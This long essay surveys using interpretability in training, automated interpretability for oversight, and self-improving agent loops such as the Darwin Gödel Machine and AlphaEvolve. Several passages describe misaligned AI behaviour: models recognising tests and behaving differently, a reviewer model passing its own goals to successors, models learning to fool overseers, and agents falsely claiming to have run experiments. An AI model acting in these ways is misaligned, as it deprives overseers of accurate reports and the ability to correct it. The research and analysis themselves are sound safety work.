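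Another example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose that 99 in 100 training texts use pirate speech, and that the model would use it 1 time in 100 before training. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), training has to move the model from −4.6 to +4.6, a change of 9.2. If the instruction supplied all of that change, training would not need to adjust the weights to produce pirate speech, and without the instruction the model would go back to using it 1 time in 100.

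Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper that McGrath co-wrote, call this "explaining away" a concept. They start from a standard result about training on rewards, in which the best possible trained model satisfies

log(new probability) = log(old probability) + (1/β) × Σᵢ log *c*ᵢ + a constant

Each *c*ᵢ measures how strongly an answer expresses one concept that the reward favours, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If a prompt used during training makes the old model more likely to give pirate answers, the prompt supplies the pirate term in the sum. Developers can also subtract a feature's score from the reward. The sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which is doubtful for a network whose concepts overlap.

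### Four methods that shape training

McGrath lists four methods that influenced Goodfire's work.

Preventative steering came out of 2025 research on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits. A developer finds the vector *v* for a trait such as malice from a difference of averages, as with the falsehood probe. During training, the developer adds a multiple of *v* to one layer's activations, so *h* becomes *h* + ε*v*, and stops adding it afterwards. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight model on strongly malicious answers. It scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice when trained without steering and 33.3 when trained with it. But steering also made the model learn harmless habits less strongly. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, the model trained without steering wrote 99% of its text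 in capitals, and the steered model wrote 51%.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept from the activations while the model trains. In the invented network, the activations would lose their pirate component, and the later layers would have to predict the text without it. Those layers might still rebuild the concept from other information, so the developer would need to find most of the directions that carry it. Deleting the direction from the gradient instead leaves the concept available to the rest of the network.

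Gradient routing lets a network learn unwanted material but confines it to a region that developers can later delete. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen examples update only chosen neurons. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they confined updates from 20 virology-related words to one set of neurons and then deleted the set. After they briefly retrained the model, including on two virology texts, its loss was higher than before the deletion by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on ordinary text. The virology increase was almost as large when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the region had absorbed related knowledge too. The method is sensitive to its settings, and it made the smaller models they tested worse at material they wanted to keep.

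Patterning works backwards from a desired internal structure to the training data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measure how giving more weight to each example would shift chosen properties of the network. They collect the results in a matrix χ and invert it:

change in the data = χ† × desired change inside the network

χ† is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. They tried this on small networks that had to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data fitted two rules equally well: proper nesting, and simply having equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. On strings where the rules disagree, networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy at applying the nesting rule. Extra examples chosen to favour counting brought this down to 0.4%, and a different set chosen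 to favour nesting raised it to 50%. The set that favoured nesting did so for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had designed it to make the counting rule more complex for the network, but it mainly made the nesting rule simpler.

The capital-letters result is most relevant to the pirate example, where the developer wants to keep one of two lessons that the model learns together. At one strength, steering kept only about half of the harmless lesson, writing in capitals, and still let through a good deal of malice. Stronger steering stopped nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals. Arithmetic and pirate speech may be easier to separate than malice and capital letters, but developers can't assume they are.

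Grant and colleagues also found that explaining away describes prompting better than it describes steering. Prompts that called for the trait lowered the model's loss on the malicious text, as the theory predicts, and reduced the pressure along the malice direction almost to zero. Steering could raise the loss, and it reversed the pressure, so that training pushed the model away from the trait. This happened for all six traits tested, including pirate speech. Steering could also reduce a trait that a model already had. McGrath similarly suggested that developers might use pirate texts to make a model less of a pirate, although Grant and colleagues describe the reversal as only part of the explanation.

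All four methods give the developer control, but the developer must know beforehand which trait, concept, region or structure to target. McGrath makes the same point about inoculation prompting, which he calls open-loop because the developer adds the same instruction regardless of what the data contains. He proposes combining methods of this kind with the gradient scores, so that the developer decides what to block based on what the scores show about each example.

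### A model that decides what another model learns

McGrath's first use for the combination is feedback in ordinary language. A user tells the model, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate." Software matches the complaint to the labels of features that recent examples strengthened, and a training method cancels the changes to those features while keeping what the model learned about arithmetic. Ordinary preference training would reduce the user's opinion to a rating.

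The argument that models would learn more from each example (sample efficiency) starts from this loss of information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a sentence that singles out one concept from a thousand carries about ten (2^10 = 1,024). The sentence also identifies which part of the model should change, whereas a rating leaves gradient descent to spread the change over everything that was active. The extra bits help only if the software matches the sentence to the right features and those features are labeled accurately.

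McGrath then replaces the user with a language model that has a constitution, a written set of principles. This reviewer would look at what the other model is about to learn from every input and decide what that model should generalise and what it should discard. McGrath calls this "giving gradient descent a choice". Constitutional AI also trains models according to written principles, but it uses them to guide the feedback a model receives from outside, whereas McGrath's reviewer would intervene in the computation of the update itself.

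For self-improvement, it matters who makes these decisions. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that he meant a language model, not a person, would look at every data point, because he wants methods that improve as computing power and model intelligence grow. If a training set had a million examples and each one noticeably strengthened 50 features, the reviewer would make 50 million decisions. People could write the constitution and check a sample, which would put the method in the middle category of the survey by Chen and colleagues, where people audit the outcomes of automatic judgements. If nobody checked a sample, one AI system would decide alone what another became.

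A better reviewer would presumably make better choices, so a company could use each model to review the training of the next. McGrath does not describe this loop, but his wish for methods that benefit from model intelligence suggests something like it. The loop would be more limited than the rewriting the 2023 author feared, because a reviewer can only choose among lessons already in the examples, and the company would still need data and a training run. Sample efficiency could make those runs much cheaper, though. Whether the gains kept growing would depend on Yudkowsky's *k*, which nobody has measured for such a loop.

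This arrangement could strengthen or weaken oversight. The reviewer would record what each example was about to teach and why it allowed or refused the change, and people could search this record after a failure. Ordinary training leaves no comparable record. But a reviewer that had acquired its own goals could pass them to its successor through many small decisions, each of which would look reasonable to people checking a sample. McGrath writes that he does not want to create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement and that Goodfire is not trying to. He says the company aims to extract knowledge from specialised scientific models and to speed up alignment techniques. Other developers could still use a published method for any purpose.

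### What Goodfire has published

Published experiments support the separate parts of this proposal better than the proposal as a whole. McGrath's essay shows a gradient split into features, but it does not demonstrate the next step, in which the model learns arithmetic but not pirate speech. He writes that algorithms for this exist but does not describe one. He writes that Goodfire's current techniques can only shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. The constitution-guided reviewer and the plan to turn a user's complaint directly into changes to the weights are both proposals. The essay gives no measurement of sample efficiency.

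Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a language model's hallucinations with interpretability-informed training that used a probe as a source of rewards. This is evidence that developers can use information from inside a network to improve training. However, the technique was different from the gradient scores, and the result doesn't test whether developers can make a model learn one lesson from an example but not another.

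In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues came closer to the February vision. They tested which sparse-autoencoder features differed significantly between the preferred and rejected answers in a widely used open dataset. This gave them a list of concepts that a model might learn from the data, including some that nobody had intended. They found that training on the dataset made a model easier to jailbreak (talk into breaking its safety rules). Users of their system can review the list and suppress or amplify individual concepts.

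To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the training examples for an eight-billion-parameter model so that the answers showed a trait such as overconfidence or excessive cheerfulness, and the model acquired the trait. They then tried inoculation prompting, steering, subtracting a concept's score from the reward, and filtering out the text fragments that expressed it. All four reduced the traits substantially in many cases, though filtering was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer.

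These results are good evidence that developers can choose concepts, but the experimenters knew which trait they had planted, and the model was small by 2026 standards. A person also makes the choices before training, for the dataset as a whole, and nothing in the procedure adjusts them as the model changes. By McGrath's definition, this is still an open loop, though a better-informed one. The use of gradient scores has spread beyond Goodfire. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes a separate method that also projects gradients onto sparse-autoencoder directions, but uses them to select which examples a model should train on.

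Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, told The Cognitive Revolution that its contracts start in the seven figures. McGrath said in the same interview that the company keeps some of its methods secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it can stop if a method turns out to be dangerous. His safety reason resembles Soares's argument for keeping some interpretability results private. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the algorithms behind the pirate example. McGrath said the work is at an early stage and that nobody should yet use these techniques to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. One reason was that developers might lose interpretability as an independent test of the finished model, which is a separate point of dispute.

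### Whether the approach can scale

Critics of hand-designed AI often cite the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Choosing the concepts a model may learn seems to build in human knowledge in the same way. McGrath replies that in intentional design, gradient descent would still do the learning, and developers would not write networks by hand or hard-wire human rules into them. They would use extra computing power to run an intelligent reviewer inside backpropagation, the most general procedure in the field. He expects this to achieve much more per unit of computing power than ordinary training does.

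This answers part of the objection, because an AI reviewer with a short constitution is more general than a list of expert rules and would improve as models do. But the reviewer can choose only among the units that interpretability tools give it, and those tools rest on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, represents each concept as a separate direction. McGrath acknowledges that networks often arrange related concepts in curved shapes, such as a loop for the days of the week, and that researchers don't yet know how to handle these shapes without a lot of effort. He told the podcast that a developer who wanted to change how a model treats dates would gain little by adjusting Monday and then waiting for a Tuesday to appear in the data. Until the tools can represent such structures as wholes, they may limit the method however much computing power developers add.

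Reviewing every example also takes computing power. If ordinary training uses one unit per example and the review adds *r* units, the method saves computing power only if the model can learn as much from fewer than 1/(1 + *r*) of the examples. If the review used four times as much computing power as the training, the model would have to learn as much from fewer than a fifth of the examples. A developer might accept using more computing power overall to get a safer model, but the argument from returns to scale would no longer apply.

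Features can also change meaning as the weights change during training, so a sparse autoencoder from the start of a run may mislabel what happens later. Early in pretraining, the model has few developed concepts to label, which is one reason McGrath expects most of the initial benefit in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may take a very long series of actions before it earns a reward, and the reviewer would have to interpret all of them. McGrath lists these as open problems, along with understanding whole circuits, and writes that the field has done little work on long series of actions.

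Developers have been slow to adopt the simpler methods too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that preventative steering is not common in production training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post defending this kind of research, still calls such methods a "massive pain" to use in frontier models. Side effects are another worry. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the research that introduced preventative steering did not check whether it changes how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. A developer who suppressed flattery might weaken refusals without noticing, the kind of unintended lesson that intentional design is supposed to catch.

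To address the scaling problem, McGrath proposes starting with broad traits such as caution or verbosity, which are fairly easy to detect and shape now, and moving on to subtler behaviours as the tools improve. He also thinks intentional design would give interpretability researchers a test they have lacked, which is whether a tool helps training produce the desired model. That would be a better test than whether a feature's label looks plausible. To settle the claim about returns to scale, developers would have to compare intentional design with ordinary training on large models, using the same computing budget for each.

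## The case that oversight needs automated interpretability to keep pace

McGrath would use interpretability during training to help decide what a model learns. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for reserving it to check finished models, and he worries that it will not be ready in time. If AI systems begin to build their successors, new models could arrive faster than people can study them. Some researchers conclude that only AI systems could inspect the new models quickly enough.

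### A race, and a test held back

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, much as an MRI does for a patient. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

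In the essay, Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, which by that estimate is at most about 3% of its concepts. The company had also traced a few circuits by hand, such as one that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search for them.

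Amodei wants to look inside models because their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they are deceptive. He compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. To test whether interpretability could do better, Anthropic had a "red team" plant a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its tasks, and asked several "blue teams" to find it. More than one succeeded, and interpretability tools helped some of them.

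In a footnote to the essay, Amodei proposes that developers treat interpretability as a test set for alignment, with reinforcement learning, constitutional AI and similar methods as the training set. Machine learning developers keep test examples out of training because a model can do well on examples it has trained on without having learned the general skill. Developers of important models should therefore be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits. They should also avoid running the interpretability test too often during one training run, because each adjustment they make in response leaks a little information about the test into training.

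Amodei expects the second kind of leak to be much slower, and a rough count supports this. If a developer runs a pass-or-fail test ten times and changes the training after each result, training gets at most ten bits of information from the test, enough to choose among 1,024 variants. Adding a probe's score to the loss for a million examples instead gives training a million graded signals, and gradient descent can lower each one. If a developer trained the coding assistant this way until its falsehood probe stopped firing, they could not tell whether the assistant had become honest or had only stopped representing falsehood along the probe's direction.

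Goodfire's reviewer would read features for every training example, which is the use the footnote warns against. McGrath commented on a draft of Amodei's essay, so the two presumably knew each other's reasons.

### What Amodei has written since

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists interpretability as the second of four defences against AI systems that act against people's wishes. The others are better training, monitoring with public disclosure, and coordination backed by law. Amodei thinks interpretability is especially valuable because it could show what a model would do in situations nobody can test. He compares it to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that is about to fail. He also argues that ordinary tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests, and a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers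 altered its internal state so that it took a test for a real situation.

The same essay describes training and interpretability as a "back-and-forth process", in which Anthropic improves Claude's training and then looks inside the model for remaining problems. This is in tension with the 2025 footnote, because each round makes the test less independent of training. A few rounds might do little harm, but Amodei does not suggest a limit.

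Amodei's view on slowing down has changed more. In 2025 he doubted that companies could slow down at all, and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of large models for four risks, including loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, argues that AI's growing ability to build the next generation could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, so companies should improve capabilities more slowly. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

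*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, and that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He therefore wants people to understand models sooner and developers to improve them more slowly. Others rely more on AI systems to do the inspecting.

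### Handing the work to AI systems

One reason to rely on automated interpretability is that AI agents could write far more than people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, supposes that a company runs 10,000 research agents, each producing 1,000 tokens per second. Together they would write close to a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average roughly 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, which doubles about every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

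Supervisors do not have to read everything. Managers of large organisations rely on samples, summaries and subordinates who report anything unusual. But at these volumes, only another AI system could work fast enough to choose the one fragment in 10,000 that a person should see. This would be true even if Lermen's estimate were a hundred times too high. Inspecting activations as well as text would add still more material.

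OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan was of this kind. It aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power, so that alignment work could grow with computing power, as capability work does, and no longer depend on the number of qualified people. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but the idea survived. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, moved to Anthropic, and his thinking inspired a milestone that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). In a 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith described the milestone as safely automating alignment research at the level of top human experts, which would not require superintelligence.

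Carlsmith's reason for automating alignment research is that solving alignment may take a great deal of work in a short time, and people are slow and few. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats this automation as part of a larger project he calls "AI for AI safety". He acknowledges that people might be unable either to do the work themselves or to automate it, which he thinks would be bad.

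By 2026 companies had begun trying to automate research. Lermen cites an Anthropic project in which agents propose and test their own ideas on weak-to-strong supervision, which means using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. OpenAI plans to build a fully automated system for AI research in general by 2028. Agents that can run alignment experiments can usually run capability experiments too, so a company that builds them for one purpose has most of what it needs for the other.

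### Why interpretability might be easier to automate

Nobody knows how to score many alignment questions, such as whether a system would accept correction. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a case study on the Alignment Forum, argues that interpretability is an exception because its results can be useful for something measurable. A good explanation of a model should help someone predict what the model will do, faster or more accurately than they could by watching its behaviour. The author counts any method that looks inside a model and outperforms behavioural methods as interpretability, whether or not it resembles today's tools.

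The proposed procedure uses two AI agents:

1. A research agent examines the target model's weights and activations and develops a method for interpreting them. It can practise on a set of training tasks.
2. The method produces a general description of the model, much as training a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features.
3. An execution agent tackles new tasks that the research agent has never seen, once with the method and once without it.
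4. The research agent's reward is the average improvement across the new tasks, counting both better answers and saved computing power.

Suppose that on one new task the execution agent makes 60 correct predictions out of 100 without the method, using 50 units of computing power, and 72 with it, using 20. If each extra correct prediction is worth one point and each unit saved a tenth of a point, the method scores 12 + 3 = 15. On another task it adds no correct predictions and uses 10 extra units, so it scores −1. The average is 7. A probe built for one task would score low, because the new tasks would be about other things.

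A suitable task takes a lot of compute to solve by running the model many times, takes little to check, and is at least in principle easier with knowledge of the model's internals. The author thinks about 25 such tasks would be enough. One example is estimating how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, and another is predicting which training examples would lower its loss most. Finding the right answers requires a compute-heavy search, but only once, because the same answers can test any number of methods. An AI judge cannot do the scoring, because the research agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

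Oversight and capability are also closely connected in these tasks. A method that picks the most useful training examples would help a developer train a stronger model. The author suggests that companies would pay for automated interpretability partly because it helps them get more out of their models, and treats better detection of scheming (a model hiding its real aims) as a beneficial side effect.

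An alternative is to score explanations directly. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has worked on a score that adds an explanation's length to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. If a model's behaviour carries 1,000 bits of surprise and a 100-bit explanation reduces that to 300, the total falls to 400. The author prefers the task-based approach because a general version of this formula may need a theoretical breakthrough. But the task-based reward has a similar weakness, because it needs a penalty for using computing power, and finding the right penalty by trial and error might take too many resources. A commenter also asked how an execution agent that never changes could use any new kind of description the research agent invents.

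Even if the procedure works, it may not produce anything people can understand. The author expects progress to level off, for at least a year, at one of these points:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A complete translation of the network into understandable terms | 5% |
| A partial account built from features, circuits or similar parts | 35% |
| A collection of separate predictors that gives people no general insight | 25% |
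| Methods that study only behaviour beat interpretability | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

In the first two cases, which together have a 40% chance, people would get a reusable account of the network. In the third, they would have a useful instrument that they did not understand. The author thinks even the partial account would help more with some safety problems than others. It might distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure, because doing so depends on the same structures as predicting a model's best performance. It would probably not reveal a plan that unfolds over much longer texts than those in the scoring tasks.

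### When it could happen

The author estimates that developing a new approach to interpretability takes between 40 and 1,000 hours. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Assuming that this horizon doubles every 100 to 250 days, the author gives a 66% chance that AI systems will take over interpretability research between 2027 and 2030.

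METR's 2026 figures imply an earlier start. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a horizon of *H* hours takes log₂(*H*/16) doublings, which is 1.3 for 40 hours, 3.3 for a person-month (about 160 hours) and 6.0 for 1,000 hours. The person-month matters because the case study assumes AI systems that match a leading company's research scientists on well-defined, month-long tasks.

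In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at roughly four months. Counting from mid-March 2026, these rates and the slowest one in the case study give the following dates:

| Doubling time | 40 hours | 160 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | August 2026 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
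| 250 days | February 2027 | June 2028 | April 2030 |

At four months per doubling, the window runs from August 2026 to March 2028, ending about two years earlier than the author's original window. Even at the slowest rate, the window ends in 2030, as the original did.

Two of these dates have already passed, and AI systems have not taken over interpretability research. OpenAI's "research intern" can handle some multi-day tasks but still works under human direction, so the lower end of the range looks more like the point at which agents become useful assistants. METR's horizon also allows a model to fail half the time, and many of its tasks have a clear right answer, which open-ended research lacks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can check the trend over the range that matters here. The dates would move earlier if several people could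 have done parts of a 1,000-hour project at the same time, because the author notes that only the longest sequential part should then count.

### Assistants trained to explain other models

A general-purpose agent has to work out how to use interpretability tools. Transluce, a research lab, proposes training AI systems specifically to examine other models and answer people's questions about them. Developers could improve these oversight assistants the way they improve other models, by training on more data, so more computing power would lead to better understanding of the models being examined.

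Two designs show how this could work. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes predictive concept decoders, in which an encoder reduces a model's activations to 16 active concepts and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. Researchers trained them on about 100 million fragments of web text, without human labels, because the model's actual behaviour provides the correct answers. Anyone who doubts a prediction can look at the 16 concepts behind it. Activation oracles, the second design, are language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Researchers trained them on about a million examples, and they generalised to versions of the target model that had been trained further.

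With such a system, the coding assistant's developer could ask whether the model had registered the two failed tests, without building a falsehood probe. The answer would still be a prediction, and Barez objects to judging these systems by how well they predict. An explanation could score well and sound right without helping an expert notice a mistake.

Barez proposes a different system, still at the planning stage, in which an agent chooses among interpretability tools and works with an expert. In his example, a doctor asks why a medical model has suggested a diagnosis. The agent reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this assumption doesn't apply to the patient and says so. The agent then finds the features or circuits behind the error, compares several ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and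 checks for side effects. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. This is a better test of oversight, but it takes up experts' time, and the reason for automating the work is that human time is short. Each correction would also make the model better at medicine, so the system would improve capabilities while it supported oversight.

### Trusting the inspector

The case depends on people being able to trust the AI systems that do the inspecting. Lermen notes that automated oversight needs a reliable, aligned overseer, and building one is among the goals of alignment research. Ordinary errors are a problem too. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the bottleneck in 2025 shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Agents sometimes claimed to have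 run ablations, experiments that remove part of a network to see what changes, when their code showed otherwise. The speaker's system for checking such work tests whether the agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But that system is also automated, and researchers don't yet have good tools for evaluating it.

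The case study scores the method instead of relying on the researcher's account of it. A dishonest research agent would still have to produce a method that worked on tasks it had never seen. This works well for any question whose correct answer people can eventually find out, but not for the questions that worry overseers most, as the case study acknowledges. An AI judge could assess whether a model's behaviour looked like scheming, but optimising against the judge for long enough would exploit its mistakes.

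Transluce's researchers have two further answers. They expect complicated properties to break down into simpler concepts that people can verify one at a time, so an assistant that understood the parts and how they combine could reason about the whole. They also note that an overseer can be much smaller than the model it examines, which makes it less likely to develop strange behaviour of its own. But a model trained against an overseer could still learn to fool it, even if the overseer were better than people at judging outputs. Using the overseer only for audits would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Amodei wants to hold interpretability back from training, but it would make the overseer less useful.

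People could also check a random sample of an inspector's findings. If they rechecked 300 findings and all of them held up, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the findings were false, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Among a million findings, that would still allow almost 10,000 errors, and a single false report that a powerful model had no hidden aims could matter more than all the other errors.

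The case study ultimately relies on timing. The author hopes that automated interpretability will arrive while developers can still control AI systems by watching their behaviour, so that people can check the new methods before they have to depend on them. But AI systems that can carry out a month-long interpretability project could probably also carry out a month-long capability project, so the time for checking might be short. Amodei's proposal to slow capability work would lengthen it.

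## The case that self-improvement gains little from interpretability

McGrath, Amodei and the 2023 author all assume that reading a network would matter a great deal, whether for rewriting it, training it or inspecting it. A fourth view is that AI systems will improve AI mostly as people already do, by changing code, data and settings and keeping whatever scores better. This works without anyone knowing what happens inside the network. If this view is right, automated interpretability would add little speed to self-improvement, and restricting it would deprive overseers of a tool without slowing self-improvement much. Self-improvement could still be fast, though, and it would leave people with stronger models that they understood no better.

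### What counts as self-improvement

Part of the disagreement, argued on AI safety forums, is over whether the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover AI systems doing AI research. In 2008, Yudkowsky had in mind a program that rewrites itself as it runs, like his seed AI. One contributor objects to using the same term for an automated research department, which works on networks that it cannot read and that may not be its own. Such a department might curate data, tune settings and improve the tasks used in reinforcement learning, much as human researchers do.

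The contributor gives the example of a system whose working memory is too small for research. If it understood its own workings, it might notice the problem and enlarge its memory directly. Without that understanding, it could notice the same weakness from its mistakes but would not know what to change, so it would have to guess, train a model and test it. The contributor therefore thinks a very fast takeoff is likely if systems rewrite themselves, and expects automated research to bring a substantial speed-up with slower feedback.

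The distinction also affects safety. Like the 2023 author, the contributor thinks a system could preserve its goals more easily by editing itself than by building an opaque successor. Another contributor worries more about a system that examines and changes its own thinking as it thinks than about one that writes code for another system, because people would have fewer chances to monitor the changes.

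A commenter asked why anyone should expect direct modification to work well, when gains in capability have come from more computing power, human research and experiments, while reading and editing networks has achieved little. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone suggested that it might work better in future because AI systems find large conceptual breakthroughs hard but can do simple, repetitive work in enormous quantities, and a readable network would give them millions of tiny circuits to adjust. That argument depends on future tools, and the self-improvement loops researchers have already built fit the first comment better.

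### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can improve itself by updating its model's weights, which is slow but lasting, or by updating its scaffold, which is faster and easier to undo. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is organised around this division. The signals it lists for weight updates are examples the model generates, the model's own evaluations of answers, and experience from acting in real or simulated environments. A developer can collect all of these without examining the model's internals.

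The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They began with a single coding agent, which consisted of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then had four steps:

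1. The program picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analysed the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposed a feature to add.
3. It wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted coding tasks and received a score. It joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

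Keeping the weaker agents matters because a change that looks useless at first may make a later one possible. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in existing software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features, which included better file editing and handling of long sessions, also helped when the researchers used a different language model. The loop had access to the agent's code, logs and scores, but not to the model's activations. Retraining the model would have taken too much computing power, so Zhang and colleagues left it to future work.

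In that system, a fixed, handwritten procedure turned the logs into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit this procedure too, so it could change how it looked for improvements. Benchmark scores still decided which agents became parents. When the task was to write reward functions for training a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, accuracy rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so a better comparison is with an existing AI reviewer, which scored 63%.

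Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ability to improve had improved. They took improvement procedures that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze them, and had them build agents to grade mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds the best agents typically scored 0.630, while the original procedure typically produced no improvement. When the procedures could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with the transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience sped up early progress but perhaps did little else. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement, and that people still fixed the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

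The transferable skills were mostly good record-keeping. One agent wrote a program to track scores across generations and kept notes. In one note, it recorded that a recent change had overcorrected a harsh paper reviewer, which now accepted 94% of papers, and the next version tightened the criteria. This is a kind of self-diagnosis, but the agent worked from its own results, and a person reading the same log could have found the problem too.

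### Searching for faster programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better algorithms. Two Gemini models propose programs, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. Automatic evaluators run and score each program. The programs and scores go into a database, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which of them to include in the next prompts.

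AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini performs constantly. The new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The earlier formula for partial speed-ups implies that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%. Another program, which assigns jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which is also a small percentage of a very large expense.

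AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so by speeding up Gemini's training it has sped up the training of its own components. But the search only had to time a matrix multiplication and check that the answer was right, which doesn't require knowing what Gemini's weights represent. Its work on hardware didn't require that knowledge either. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that engineers now use it regularly to design the company's AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the model's quality also improved.

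### Automated experiments on training

Other loops change the training recipe, the code and settings that determine how a model learns. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, built a simple one called autoresearch. In autoresearch, as described in *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026), an agent edits the training script of a small language model, runs one training job and measures the loss on text held out of training. It keeps the edit if the loss falls and reverts it otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

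A more elaborate version comes from Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They gave agents separate specialities, such as architecture, data or optimisation, and a shared record of what every agent had tried. For each trial an agent wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and submitted it, and a program that the agents could not edit measured the result. People chose no trials and repaired none. The agents submitted 1,197 trials on three tasks:

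- On Parameter Golf, which asks for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains within ten minutes on eight chips, the agents reduced the loss by 0.81% from a strong public entry.
- On NanoChat-D12, a small language model with a fixed training budget, they raised the score on a set of language tests by 38.7%.
- On a task that asks for an image classifier with at least 96% accuracy, they cut the training time by 4.59%.

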